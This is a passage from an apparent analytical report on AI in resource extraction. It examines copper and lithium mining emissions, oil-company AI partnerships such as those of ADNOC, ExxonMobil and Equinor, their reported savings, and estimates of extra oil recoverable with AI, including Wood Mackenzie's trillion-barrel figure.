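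The source of the electricity matters just as much. Zambia gets most of its power from dams, but drought has cut their output, and Equity Axis describes new coal-fired capacity meant partly to supply the mines. With coal power at about 1 kilogram of CO2 per kWh, the 1,700 kWh used per tonne of copper would cause 1.7 tonnes of emissions, or about 500,000 tonnes a year for the whole mine. With hydropower, the figure would be close to zero. Prospecting software cannot determine how a mine is powered, but a company could give more weight to deposits near clean power when it ranks its targets.

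Emissions from lithium production depend mainly on the type of deposit. Estimates for lithium carbonate, a common battery ingredient, are around 3 to 5 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne when it comes from salty groundwater (brine), and 15 to 20 tonnes when it comes from hard rock. Companies evaporate brine in the sun, while hard rock, the type of deposit at Manono, has to be crushed and then roasted at over 1,000°C, often with coal.

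### Counting the benefits of new metal

Most of these emissions are small compared with those the metals can help avoid in use. A 60 kWh battery needs about 50 kilograms of lithium carbonate, which causes up to a tonne of emissions if it comes from hard rock. KoBold's estimate that Mingomba holds enough copper for 100 million electric cars implies 90 kilograms per car, or roughly 0.4 tonnes of emissions. A petrol car that burns 1,000 litres a year emits about 2.3 tonnes from its exhaust. An electric car that uses 2,500 kWh a year, on a grid at 0.4 kilograms per kWh, causes about 1 tonne. The saving of 1.3 tonnes a year would offset the emissions from the copper and lithium in just over a year. The rest of the battery adds several tonnes more, so the electric car takes longer to bring its total emissions below those of the petrol car, and longer still on a grid that burns mostly coal.

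A new mine deserves only part of the credit for the saving, though. A car needs many materials, and the mine supplies only one of them. Copper also goes into data centres, air conditioners and ordinary buildings. Most importantly, the carmaker might have bought its copper elsewhere. Producing 300,000 tonnes of copper a year would cause 0.9 to 1.5 million tonnes of emissions, at 3 to 5 tonnes per tonne of copper. If all of it replaced copper from 0.39% ore, the lower electricity use alone would cut emissions by about 0.8 million tonnes a year, at 0.5 kilograms per kWh. The new mine would probably lower the copper price a little, so some costlier mines would produce less and buyers would use somewhat more copper.

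The argument is weaker for some other metals. Gold attracts more exploration spending than any other mineral, but very little gold is used in clean energy. Software that made gold easier to find would mostly add mining emissions, without a comparable cut in emissions later.

### Whether discovery limits supply

AI prospecting can affect emissions only if a shortage of known deposits is one of the limits on supply. That doesn't seem to be the case in the Copperbelt at present. Lester cites a US Geological Survey estimate of 152 million tonnes of copper in known deposits there and another 168 million tonnes undiscovered. Zambia and Congo together produce about 4 million tonnes a year, so the known copper would last nearly 40 years at that rate.

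Zambia wants to produce 3 million tonnes of copper a year by 2031, up from 890,000 in 2025. Closing that gap would take seven mines the size of Mingomba, and Mingomba may not open in time. Peyper (2026), in *Zambia's 3m ton copper target remains a tall order*, stresses the enormous investment this will require. Equity Axis considers reliable electricity a tighter limit than capital or ore grades. Lester points to Congo, which has the same geology and raised its copper output from about a million tonnes in 2010 to over 3 million in 2024. He attributes the increase to a better climate for investment.

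The delay after a discovery is also long. S&P Global, a market-data company, found in 2023 that 127 mines had taken an average of 15.7 years to go from discovery to production. If better drilling plans saved a year, they would shorten that average by about 6%, but permits, financing and construction would take as long as before.

Discovery could still limit supply later. S&P Global counted 239 major copper deposits found between 1990 and 2023, only 14 of them in the last ten years. This probably overstates the decline, since companies often take years to recognise how large a find is, but shallow deposits are running out and companies will need to find ore soon for the mines of the 2040s. Richer deposits are also easier to finance. Investors who would not fund a deep, wet mine at 0.39% copper may fund one at 3.64%, so software that helps companies find richer ore could increase supply even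 where plenty of poorer ore is already known.

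## Company records: partnerships and reported results

Oil companies have announced many partnerships with technology companies since 2017, and several now report that AI has saved them hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The announcements are good evidence of what the technology is for but much weaker evidence of what it has achieved, because the companies rarely explain what they compared their results with or how much of the gain came from other changes made at the same time.

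### General cloud services and tools built for extraction

An oil company with a general cloud contract rents storage and computing and decides what to run. Chevron signed a seven-year contract of this kind in October 2017, making Microsoft its main cloud provider. In 2020, BP agreed to move more of its computing to Amazon's cloud, and Amazon agreed to buy more renewable power from BP. The same servers can handle payroll, safety records and seismic data, so the size of such a contract is weak evidence of its effect on oil production.

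Other agreements specify a task in exploration or production. In April 2018 the French oil company Total and Google announced that they would develop AI to interpret seismic images and analyse technical documents. Google said in 2020 that it would stop building custom AI for extraction, but it still works with oil companies. S&P Global's *Oil companies race for AI edge in upstream projects* (2025) reports that Kuwait's state oil company, KPC, has AI projects with Google and Microsoft, but does not include details of what Google supplies.

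A general cloud service can also become part of an extraction tool when another company builds on it. In September 2019 Chevron and Microsoft joined Schlumberger (now SLB) to develop petroleum software that runs on Microsoft's cloud. An oil company that buys such software from SLB may have a contract with Microsoft that contains no reference to oil.

In the best-known partnership, ExxonMobil and Microsoft (2019) announced on 22 February 2019 that ExxonMobil's shale subsidiary, XTO Energy, would use Microsoft's cloud, machine learning, business software and connected sensors in the Permian Basin. According to AOG Digital's *Exxon, Microsoft Ink Cloud Computing Deal for U.S. Shale*, ExxonMobil held 1.6 million acres there. The company planned to use AI to analyse data from drilling and completions (the work, including fracturing, that prepares a drilled well to produce) and expected to detect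 equipment leaks immediately.

Unusually, the companies gave a production target, saying they expected the technology to support growth of up to 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025, counting both oil and gas. Roussilhe and colleagues base their emissions estimate on this figure.

ExxonMobil's Permian output reached 300,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day in late 2018, up 93% in a year, and the company aimed for 600,000 by 2025. The 50,000 barrels a day expected from the technology would be a sixth of the planned increase, or about four months of growth at the 2018 pace. In 2024 ExxonMobil bought Pioneer Natural Resources, one of the basin's largest producers, so its total output in 2025 can't show whether the technology delivered those barrels. To find out, ExxonMobil would have to compare similar wells that it managed with and without the new tools.

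### ADNOC's agreements

Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, has signed several agreements for tools plainly meant for extraction. One is a $340 million contract for ENERGYai, a system of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. JPT lists seismic analysis, geological modelling and real-time process monitoring among its uses. The developer is AIQ, a joint venture between ADNOC and a unit of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. ENERGYai runs on Microsoft's cloud and uses OpenAI's models, so both companies were supplying technology for ADNOC's exploration work before OpenAI signed its own agreement in 2026.

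In November 2025 ADNOC launched another system, AiPSO, with SLB and the software company Cognite (ADNOC, 2025). It monitors wells and processing plants and helps engineers adjust them, which ADNOC says now takes minutes instead of days. AiPSO started at eight fields, and ADNOC intends to install it at all 25 of its onshore and offshore fields by 2027. The stated aims include higher production capacity, which is the most a company could produce. Actual output can be lower, for example when governments agree to limit supply.

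ADNOC made a broader agreement with Microsoft in the same week. Masdar (2025), Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, announced that ADNOC and Microsoft would develop agents for use across ADNOC's business to improve efficiency and lower emissions. Masdar and ADNOC's investment company, XRG, would in turn help supply energy for Microsoft's data centres.

A year later, on 2 November 2026, ADNOC signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* that the agreement makes ADNOC the first energy company to use Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing agents. G42 will provide the computing in the United Arab Emirates. ADNOC will first use the system to plan how to develop oil and gas fields. It expects to produce a complete development plan in hours rather than months, with people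 overseeing the major decisions.

The companies also plan to connect production with refining, sales and trading, so that agents can consider prices and profit margins before any oil is extracted. ADNOC's statement, reproduced in Webindia123's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* (2026), refers to "greater value from reservoir to market". A system that plans for value could recommend developing a field sooner or postponing it while prices are low, so the effect on output will depend on which plans ADNOC approves.

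ADNOC also has a commercial reason to publicise good results. Semafor's *AI energy firm born out of ADNOC and G42 eyes US* (2026) reports that AIQ is pitching the tools it developed for ADNOC to oil and gas companies abroad.

### Chevron's power sale to Microsoft

Chevron is the supplier in its 2026 agreement with Microsoft, under which it will sell Microsoft gas-fired power for data centres in West Texas for 20 years. According to JPT, Chevron expects the project to generate more than $10 billion in state and local taxes and nearly 2,000 jobs. Microsoft says it needs the power to meet customers' demand for AI and cloud services.

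The agreement is evidence that AI is creating demand for natural gas, but not that AI helps Chevron find or produce more of it. Emissions from burning the gas would be Scope 1 for the power plant's owner and Scope 2 for Microsoft. If Chevron rented some of the data centre's computing to interpret seismic surveys, that use would be comparable to the cloud contracts, but the terms of a power sale can't show how much computing Chevron uses or for what.

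### Undisclosed terms

The announcements give few of the terms that would help an outsider to judge the effect on production.

| Agreement | Contract value | Output target |
|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil and Microsoft, 2019 | Undisclosed | Up to 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025 |
| ADNOC and AIQ, ENERGYai | $340 million | None announced |
| ADNOC and SLB, AiPSO, 2025 | Not announced | Higher capacity, no figure |
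| ADNOC, OpenAI and G42, 2026 | Undisclosed | None announced |
| Chevron and Microsoft, power sale, 2026 | Undisclosed | Not applicable |

The method of payment, as well as the amount, affects OpenAI's financial interest in ADNOC's oil production. If ADNOC pays OpenAI for each use of its models, OpenAI earns as much from a question about payroll as from an equally long one about a reservoir. If OpenAI instead receives a share of the value created, it earns more when ADNOC sells more oil.

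The mix of work under each contract is usually unknown too. Seismic imaging might account for 90% of a $100 million cloud bill at one company and 10% at another. Contract values would not be enough to estimate enabled emissions, even if every company published them. An outsider would also need to know what the oil company used the computing for and how that changed its drilling or production plans.

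### Reported savings at Equinor, ADNOC and Aramco

The main claims about results come from Equinor (2026), ADNOC (2024) and Devon Energy (2025), a US shale producer. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s Adnoc Uses AI to Reduce Unplanned Shutdowns by Half* (2025) and S&P Global reported other claims that executives made in speeches.

| Company | Reported result | Period | Type of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor | $130 million in value and savings | 2025 | Mostly cost |
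| ADNOC | $500 million in value | 2023 | Not specified |
| ADNOC | Half as many unplanned shutdowns | By November 2025 | Time in operation |
| Aramco | $4 billion saved | 2024 | Cost |
| BP | Wells planned 90% faster | By July 2025 | Speed |
| Devon | Drilling costs down 12%, completion costs down 15% | 2025 | Cost |

Equinor gives the most detail, reporting savings of more than $330 million for itself and its partners since 2020. It attributes $120 million of this to predictive maintenance, which uses 24,000 sensors to monitor over 700 rotating machines. That is about $29,000 per machine a year, a believable figure for equipment whose failure can stop a platform. Equinor says it mainly uses "traditional" machine learning on its operational data, so these savings are not evidence about chatbots or agents.

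Another $12 million in savings came from planning the third phase of the Johan Sverdrup field, where software generated thousands of options and found one that nobody had considered. That is about 1% of the project's roughly $1.3 billion cost. Engineers with more time might have found the same option, but Equinor can at least trace this specific decision to the software. Equinor does not break down the remaining $200 million or so.

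Equinor gives no dollar value for its seismic interpretation tool, the part of its account that matters most for future production. The tool raised the company's interpretation capacity tenfold, and Equinor used it on 2 million square kilometres in 2025. That is about the size of Norway's continental shelf, so the total probably includes surveys abroad or counts some ground more than once. It measures how much data the software processed, not how often the interpretation was right or whether it changed where Equinor drilled.

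ADNOC's $500 million in value is harder to assess because the company attributes it to more than 30 tools without giving a baseline or breakdown. The figure could include extra oil sales, avoided repairs and saved staff time. Some of it may well come from producing more oil. ADNOC says one tool, AR360, increases the share of oil that its wells eventually recover, and another, Robowell, raises production capacity by operating valves remotely.

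Fewer shutdowns can also raise output. If a plant loses 4% of its operating time to unplanned shutdowns, halving them would raise its time in operation from 96% to 98%, and its annual output by about 2%. But ADNOC's chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, said only that more than 200 uses of AI were "helping" to halve unplanned shutdowns, so better spare parts or more frequent inspections could account for much of the improvement.

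Aramco claims a much larger saving. Amin Nasser, chief executive of the Saudi state oil company, told a 2025 conference that around 500 uses of AI had saved $4 billion the year before. Aramco produced about 12.4 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2024, so that is nearly 90 cents a barrel. Equinor's $130 million is about 17 cents a barrel on production of roughly 2.1 million a day, or less if the calculation includes its partners' barrels. Aramco may have used AI more widely or defined savings more loosely, but nobody outside the company can tell because it has not published its method.

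### Claims about speed

Nasser also said that AI had cut seismic work from months to weeks and then to days. An anonymous source at a European oil producer told S&P Global that seismic work probably took 5% of the time in technical projects and getting approvals took the other 95%. If that guess is right, doing the seismic work ten times faster would save only 4.5% of the total time. Cutting months from ADNOC's development planning is valuable, but the benefit is limited in the same way because building the platforms, wells and pipelines takes years.

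BP's then chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, said that AI detected kicks with 98% accuracy. A kick is a sudden flow of fluid from the rock into a well, which can lead to a blowout. Kicks are rare, as faults are in seismic images, so high accuracy alone shows little. To judge the system, engineers would need to know the share of kicks it caught and the number of false alarms.

*ADNOC’s agentic AI moment*, an article from ADIPEC, the energy conference that ADNOC hosts, reports a tenfold speed-up in seismic interpretation and a 70% gain in precision in early tests of ENERGYai. Precision usually means the share of flagged features that are correct. It can't exceed 100%, so a 70% relative gain is possible only if fewer than 59% of the features flagged by the earlier method were correct. The gain may be real, but it could be due as much to a weak earlier method as to a strong new tool.

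### Equinor's discoveries in the North Sea

Discoveries are more direct evidence about volume than savings are. Rigzone's *Equinor Proves More Oil and Gas around Sleipner, Troll* quotes Equinor as saying it had taken part in 26 exploration wells in the wider Troll area since 2018, 19 of which made discoveries. This 73% success rate is far above the 24% in the earlier example, where a prospect must meet four conditions that each have a 70% chance of being met.

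Much of the difference probably comes from the location. Geologists already know that the area around a producing field has a source of oil, a reservoir rock and a working seal. If each of these has a 95% chance of being present at a new prospect and the trap has a 70% chance, the chance that all four are present is 60%. If the company can use better images to choose prospects where the trap has an 85% chance, the overall chance rises to 73%. Better images add 13 percentage points in this example, compared with 36 from the location.

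Equinor (2026) attributes its exploration success in the Sleipner and Troll areas partly to seismic surveys with seabed sensors, 4D seismic (repeated surveys that show how a reservoir changes) and reprocessing of old data. These methods mainly improve the data and images. Equinor's AI tool may have helped people interpret them, but a success rate for the whole area does not show how much the tool contributed and how much the new sensors did. A useful test would compare the prospects that interpreters choose from the same improved images with and without the tool.

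The success rate also counts small and large discoveries equally. One of the new finds, Byrding C, holds an estimated 4–8 million barrels. Equinor wants to produce around 1.2 million barrels of oil equivalent a day on the Norwegian shelf until 2035, and Byrding C would cover three to seven days of that production. Small finds can still matter because companies can connect them cheaply to existing platforms. Equinor says the ageing fields around Sleipner need new discoveries to stay profitable, so a modest find could also keep older wells producing for longer.

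Equinor's overall goal is to hold its Norwegian output at the 2020 level. Output from its old fields is declining, so if AI helps Equinor meet the goal, it will have raised production above what it would otherwise have been, even though the annual total stays flat.

### Devon's cheaper wells

Devon credits its lower costs to AI agents, changes in well design, and simul-frac, in which a crew fractures two wells at the same time. Simul-frac does not depend on AI. In Devon Energy's *Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), executives described it as a key contributor in the Delaware Basin, part of the Permian, where completion efficiency had risen 12% since the start of the year. They expected to use it in up to 60% of that year's programme.

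A change of operator produced an even larger gain. Devon took over a drilling rig in the Eagle Ford shale of Texas as it ended a partnership with BPX. On its first pad there, Devon drilled more than 40% faster than the partnership had on recent wells, and costs fell by nearly 50%. Devon attributed the lower costs to faster drilling, better well design and changes in its supply chain. If Devon had installed a new AI system there in the same month, a before-and-after comparison would have included all of these gains in the software's measured effect.

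Devon's wider plan to raise its annual free cash flow by $1 billion has the same problem. The company expected $300 million from lower capital costs, $250 million from production, $300 million from better commercial contracts and $150 million from corporate costs such as interest. Of the $400 million it expected by the end of 2025, half came from renegotiated contracts for transporting and processing its output. Fees under some of the old contracts were twice as high. AI may have helped with parts of the plan, but a large share of the early gains came from better bargaining.

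Devon's record also shows that cheaper wells do not always lead to more oil production. The company started 2025 expecting to run 14 drilling rigs in the Delaware Basin and planned to cut this to 11 in the second half of the year. Drilling had become 7% faster, which would let about 13 rigs do the work of 14, so other changes must account for most of the reduction. Devon cut its planned capital spending by $100 million and raised its oil output forecast by only 1%. Its chief executive, Clay Gaspar, said the company was using the gains to reduce spending "rather than growing production in a saturated oil market".

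That decision depended on the market. If the oil price rises, Devon can use the same efficiency to drill more wells. Part of the plan also raises output directly, because the $250 million from production includes money from reducing downtime and slowing the decline of existing wells.

More recent results are also hard to attribute to machine learning. For the second quarter of 2026, Devon Energy (2026) reported oil output 2% above the midpoint of its forecast and capital spending 2% below forecast, and partly credited advanced technology for the lower spending. Devon's forecasts may have been cautious. The company had also just completed a merger, so comparing its costs with those of earlier years would mix two sets of wells.

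### Separating AI from other changes

Even a careful company has to base its estimate of savings on events that did not happen. Suppose software warns that a compressor is about to fail, and engineers repair it during a planned stop. The company calculates that a failure would have closed a 50,000-barrel-a-day platform for two days. At $70 a barrel, it records a benefit of $7 million.

If the crew would have noticed the fault in time on half of such occasions, the warning's expected benefit falls from $7 million to $3.5 million. The oil would also have stayed in the reservoir during a shutdown, and the company might have produced it later. Assuming the company would have recovered all of that oil five years later, and discounts future income at 10% a year, reduces the expected benefit to about $1.3 million. The warning would add almost nothing to the field's total production.

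Adding up the benefits of many tools can also count the same benefit twice. For example, a company might credit one avoided shutdown to both a maintenance program and a production optimiser. A company that adds up 500 separate claims has to remove such overlaps, and Aramco's headline figure does not show whether Aramco did.

A company can do much better by introducing a tool in stages. ADNOC's AiPSO is a good opportunity, because it started at eight fields and will take until 2027 to reach the other 17. ADNOC could compare the change at the two groups of fields over the same period:

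effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A is the average performance of the eight fields and B is that of the other 17, each measured before (0) and after (1) the launch. If the share of time wells operate rises from 90% to 94% at the eight fields and from 90% to 93% at the others, the estimated effect is one percentage point, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the eight fields alone would give four.

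A difference-in-differences comparison assumes that the fields with AiPSO and the fields without it would have changed by the same amount if neither group had the tool. That could be wrong if ADNOC started with the fields that had the best sensors or the most room for improvement. Choosing the order of the fields at random would largely solve the problem. The comparison also has to happen before AiPSO reaches every field, because afterwards there will be no group without it.

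### Industry forecasts

Consultants have produced much larger figures for the industry as a whole. Rystad Energy, a research and consulting firm that advises oil companies, forecasts in *Digital and AI in upstream oil and gas* that exploration and production companies will gain close to $500 billion from digital technology, including AI, between 2026 and 2030. It expects lower costs and higher production to contribute roughly equally, with faster development adding some value.

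The $500 billion total also includes gains that companies already have. Rystad expects the annual value in 2030 to be $80 billion higher than in 2025. If it rises in equal steps of $16 billion a year, the increases add up to 16 + 32 + 48 + 64 + 80 = $240 billion over the five years. The other $260 billion, just over half of the total, would come from the 2025 level of $52 billion a year continuing for five years.

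An annual value of $52 billion is high but not absurd. The world produces roughly 60 billion barrels of oil equivalent a year, so $52 billion comes to nearly 90 cents a barrel. That is about the same as Aramco's claim for AI alone and five times Equinor's. Rystad cites ADNOC's $500 million and Equinor's savings as signs that returns are already visible, so its forecast relies in part on company figures that outsiders cannot check.

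Corner's *Key digital initiatives could save oil and gas industry over US$320 billion* reports an earlier Rystad estimate of savings over five years in five areas, including drilling, maintenance and logistics. The newer figure is higher partly because it includes the value of extra production, so the rise from $320 billion to $500 billion does not measure how fast the technology improved.

The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that upstream oil and gas companies could gain $230 billion a year from AI, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *AI could unlock $230 billion in annual upstream oil and gas value*. Rystad's figure, by contrast, is a forecast of what companies will gain. McKinsey examined more than 550 uses and attributed nearly half of the value to the top ten and about 95% to the top 60. A company that reports 200 or 500 uses of AI may therefore get most of its benefit from a few of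 them, so the number of uses is a poor measure of progress.

McKinsey's result is also sensitive to its assumptions about output. It values the industry's annual production at about $2 trillion, using a margin of $50 per barrel of oil equivalent. Raising production by 1% would be worth $20 billion a year, as much as cutting the industry's roughly $1 trillion of annual spending by 2%. But if every company produced more, the oil price would probably fall, reducing the margin on every barrel.

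Rystad makes the more modest point that AI mostly helps average operators catch up with the best ones, which in US shale are already close to the physical limits of drilling. It estimates the average potential improvement at close to 10% for US land wells and 15–20% for complex deepwater wells. The figure for land wells is close to the gain in drilling speed in Fox's large set of wells, but well below the gains in the smaller trials.

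### Slow adoption

The companies that publish results are mostly the ones that started early. Rystad Energy's *The $500 billion case for digital and AI* (2026) estimates that early adopters are four to five years ahead of the next group and almost a decade ahead of the slowest. Equinor's and ADNOC's results are therefore a poor guide to what a typical company has achieved.

Rystad estimates that exploration and production companies spent around $25 billion on digital technology and AI in 2025, only about 2.5% of their total spending based on McKinsey's figures. It expects the annual market to exceed $35 billion by 2030. At that pace, companies would spend roughly $150 billion over the five years of the forecast. If Rystad's estimate of $500 billion in value does not already deduct this spending, it is a large cost to subtract.

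Rystad regards deployment, rather than the technology, as the main obstacle. Moving older systems to the cloud can take several years, and security checks add months. Training data take years to accumulate, and a model built for one field or machine rarely works on another without substantial changes. The IEA lists poor access to data, missing digital infrastructure, a shortage of skills and unhelpful regulation as barriers to AI across the energy sector.

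Engineers may not follow the advice of a system their company has bought. In the Permian pilot by Croce and colleagues, the operator changed how it ran only 50 of 441 wells. A company could truthfully report that AI monitors all of its wells even if the AI affects how only one in nine is run.

Agents could speed up adoption if they can work with many kinds of data without retraining. In Rystad's faster scenario, such breakthroughs raise the annual value to $150 billion in 2030 and more than $300 billion in 2035, compared with $178 billion in 2035 in its main forecast. Rystad considers this capability emerging rather than proven. Even very capable agents would not remove every delay, since a government still has to approve a new field and the partners still have to agree to pay for it.

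## Estimates of how much more oil and gas could be extracted

Published estimates of the oil that AI could add range from 50,000 barrels a day at one company to more than a trillion barrels worldwide. The largest estimates are of the oil that companies could recover if they all matched the best operators. Others cover all digital technologies, or give costs rather than volumes. None measures the oil that AI has already added.

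### How Wood Mackenzie reached a trillion barrels

Wood Mackenzie starts with the roughly 8 trillion barrels in the world's conventional fields, of which companies expect to recover 29%. It then calculates how much more they would recover if every field did as well as the better performers among similar fields. "Top quartile" means the 75th percentile of similar fields, and "best in class" means the 90th.

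| Scenario | Average recovery factor | Increase × 8 trillion barrels | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current plans | 29% | – | – |
| Top quartile | 34% | 400 billion | 470 billion |
| Best in class | 41% | 960 billion | Over 1,000 billion |

The published gains are slightly higher than the result of the simple multiplication because the oil in place is somewhat more than 8 trillion barrels and the recovery factors are rounded. For example, if 8.2 trillion barrels are in place and the recovery factor rises from 28.6% to 34.3%, the gain is 467 billion barrels.

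*How AI can unlock an extra trillion barrels of oil*, by Flowers, Latham and colleagues, gives the improvement as "6-12%", meaning percentage points of the oil in place. A 12% increase in the oil recovered would be much smaller, about 280 billion barrels, because companies expect to recover about 2.3 trillion barrels in total.

### How the tool picks similar fields

The AI in this study compares oil fields. Wood Mackenzie has data on more than 30,000 fields, with over 60 attributes for each, including the type of rock, its porosity, the thickness of the oil, the water depth, the tax terms and the kind of company in charge. The tool scores the difference between two fields by a measure called Gower's distance, which in its basic form is an average over the attributes:

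distance = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

For a numerical attribute, d is the difference between the two fields' values divided by the full range across all fields. For a category, d is 0 if the fields match and 1 if they don't. Suppose two fields differ by 6 points in porosity, out of a range of 30, and by 1,000 metres in depth, out of a range of 5,000. Both are sandstone, but a state company runs one and a private company runs the other. The four values of d are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 1, so the distance between the fields is their average, 0.35.

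For each field larger than 50 million barrels, the tool finds the 100 closest matches, called analogues, and ranks their recovery factors. For example, a field with 1,000 million barrels in place and an expected recovery factor of 30% would yield an extra 60 million barrels in the first scenario if the 75th percentile of its analogues is 36%, and an extra 130 million in the second if the 90th percentile is 43%. Wood Mackenzie did this for more than 2,500 fields and added up the results.

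This is a sensible way to find fields that deserve a closer look, and it is better than having an analyst pick a few familiar comparisons. But some fields can recover more than others even if every operator does equally good work. Suppose recovery differs only because of geology that the 60 attributes miss, such as small fractures, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The 90th percentile would then be nearly 8 points above the average. The method would count that gap as a potential gain for a typical field, although no operator could achieve it.

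Wood Mackenzie's own figures suggest that poor practice does not fully explain the gap between expected and best-in-class oil recovery. State-controlled companies expect to recover 28% of their oil and could reach 39% on the best-in-class measure, a gap of 11 points. The Majors, the largest private oil companies, expect 33% and could reach 47%, a gap of 14 points. If poor practice were the main cause, the gap should be smaller at the Majors, which have the best technology.

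### What AI contributes to the trillion barrels

The additional oil would come from more wells, better injection of water or gas, and other established methods. Wood Mackenzie says the gain requires only practices already in use elsewhere. AI helps identify which fields are underperforming, but a company would still have to work out why its field is underperforming and then pay for the drilling. Some of the gain would probably come anyway, since recovery factors have tended to rise over time without this tool.

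The companies with the best-known AI programmes have relatively little to gain. According to Wood Mackenzie, Norway is already close to its recovery limit, and the United Arab Emirates, where ADNOC operates, is on course to recover close to 50%. State-controlled companies hold about two-thirds of the additional oil, mainly because they hold most of the oil in place. The countries with the largest top-quartile gains are Iran, Venezuela, Iraq and Russia. Wood Mackenzie says that Russia and much of OPEC have less access to technology and face difficult tax terms, rocks and fluids. A better list of analogues would help with only some of these problems.

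Nearly all of the best-in-class gain is onshore (63%) or in shallow water (31%). Deepwater fields account for less than 6%, partly because they are expensive to run, so companies recover the oil quickly.

### How much of it companies might produce

Wood Mackenzie concedes that it may be unrealistic to expect best-in-class performance everywhere, but thinks top-quartile performance should be achievable. 470 billion barrels is therefore a more reasonable figure to quote than a trillion, though it is still very uncertain.

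Wood Mackenzie's report says that much of the additional oil is likely to be viable at current prices. But *A trillion more barrels of oil* (Beer, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson who said a month later that much of it was "sub-commercial in current conditions", and that some of the conditions for recovering it were unlikely to be met in a way that would add materially to reserves. Most of the additional oil therefore fits the definition of technically recoverable resources better than that of "reserves", the term Wood Mackenzie uses.

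Demand also limits how much extra oil companies could sell. Wood Mackenzie expects the world to use just under 1 trillion barrels between now and 2050, and fields already in production to fall almost 300 billion barrels short of that. Even the top-quartile gain is larger than this gap. Another trillion barrels would roughly double the supply from existing fields, and companies could not sell most of the extra oil before 2050 if demand were close to the forecast.

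Beer quotes one critic of the study, the analyst Ketan Joshi, who multiplied a trillion barrels by 0.43 tonnes of CO2 per barrel to get 430 billion tonnes, about as much as the world emitted between 2012 and 2023. That total assumes that companies produce all of the oil and that customers burn it in addition to what they would have burned otherwise. Joshi did not expect that to happen, and said that the software could not unlock a trillion barrels. Burning enough oil to fill the 300-billion-barrel gap would release about 130 billion tonnes, though other producers might have supplied much of that oil anyway.

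Andrew Latham, who co-wrote the study, argues in Axios' *AI could unleash a trillion more barrels of oil* that the world already has ample oil for any likely level of demand, so the finding may have "no impact on emissions from oil consumption". That would be true only if the additional oil had no effect on price, or if buyers ignored the price. If better recovery makes oil cheaper, people will probably use somewhat more of it.

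### Goldman Sachs on US shale

The investment bank Goldman Sachs made a much smaller estimate, limited to US shale, in a note to investors in September 2024. It said AI could raise shale reserves by 10 to 30 billion barrels and reduce "about 30% of the costs of a new shale well", according to *AI likely to weigh on oil prices over the next decade* (2024), a Reuters report published by Kitco.

The first figure is ambiguous. Bloomberg's *AI Expected to Dampen Oil Prices Over Next Decade, Goldman Says* (2024) reports it as a 30% cut in shale costs. It could also mean that AI can affect 30% of the costs and would save only part of that share. The second reading fits the rest of Goldman's note better. Goldman assumed a 25% productivity gain, based on companies that adopted AI early, and calculated that the price needed to justify new wells would fall by $5 a barrel. A 25% saving on 30% of the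 costs is 7.5% overall, and $5 is 7.5% of about $67, a realistic price for shale. If a well's whole cost fell by 30%, that price would drop by up to $20.

The estimate of 10 to 30 billion barrels rests on a separate assumption that AI raises recovery factors in shale by 10–20%. These percentages are relative, so a field that would have yielded 8% of its oil would yield 8.8% to 9.6%. Argus Media rightly calls this increase hypothetical.

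Goldman describes the extra 10 to 30 billion barrels as an 8–20% increase in reserves, which implies a starting total of about 125 to 150 billion barrels. That is around three times the 46 billion barrels of proved US reserves that the EIA reported for the end of 2024, so Goldman must be using a broader definition that includes oil that companies have yet to prove. At the recent US output of roughly 13 million barrels a day, the extra oil would last between two and six years.

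Goldman's analysts, including Callum Bruce, called AI a continuation of the productivity improvements of recent decades, so ordinary forecasts of shale output may already include part of the gain.

### The IEA's two estimates

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has published separate estimates for digital technology and for AI, which are easy to confuse. IEA (2017) estimated that widespread use of digital technology could raise the world's technically recoverable oil and gas by around 5%. The estimate covers sensors, fibre-optic cables, robots, automated rigs and better seismic processing. In the same report, the IEA described AI as a further option that was still in its infancy.

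The agency started from 1.4 trillion tonnes of oil equivalent and put the gain at up to 75 billion tonnes, or more than ten years of world oil and gas consumption at the time. At about 7.3 barrels to the tonne, that is around 550 billion barrels of oil equivalent. The total looks close to Wood Mackenzie's 470 billion barrels, but much of it is gas:

| Resource | Increase |
|---|---|
| Conventional oil | 3% |
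| Conventional gas | 3% |
| Unconventional oil | 3% |
| Unconventional gas | 15% |

These percentages give 75 billion tonnes only if unconventional gas, which is mostly shale gas, makes up about a fifth of the total, in which case it would supply roughly half of the gain. The IEA expects more from shale because companies recover only 15–35% of its gas, compared with up to 90% in a conventional reservoir. It gives the same 15% for shale oil, but most unconventional oil is very heavy oil or bitumen, for which digital tools do little.

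The 2017 report also estimates that existing digital technology could cut production costs by 10–20%. This figure is based on conversations with operators and service companies, which have some interest in an optimistic estimate.

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that AI could lower the cost of a new deepwater oil project by up to 10%. Its example is a field with 25 million barrels, which costs about $10 a barrel to develop and $15 a barrel to run. A 10% saving on both would be $2.50 a barrel, or about $63 million over the life of the field. The savings would come from drilling fewer exploration wells, placing production wells better, running more operations remotely and wasting less material, though spending on data would rise.

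The 10% figure comes from the agency's Widespread Adoption Case, which is not a forecast. The case includes only AI tools that already exist and assumes that companies overcome many of the obstacles to using them. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the energy sector is still not taking full advantage of AI. The agency also doubts that AI can cut costs at all oil and gas sites, because many older ones lack the necessary equipment and would be expensive to refit.

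The 2025 report does not estimate how many more barrels AI would make recoverable. Saving $2.50 a barrel would make some marginal fields worth developing, but estimating how many would require a list of undeveloped fields and their costs.

Press accounts often conflate these figures. Beer reports that the energy analyst Amory Lovins agreed that AI could cut production costs by as much as 20%, or 30% for new shale wells. The 20% matches the top of the IEA's 2017 range for all digital technology, and the 30% matches the more generous reading of Goldman's note. The IEA's figure for AI alone is 10%, and it applies only to new deepwater projects.

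### Emissions from the ExxonMobil target

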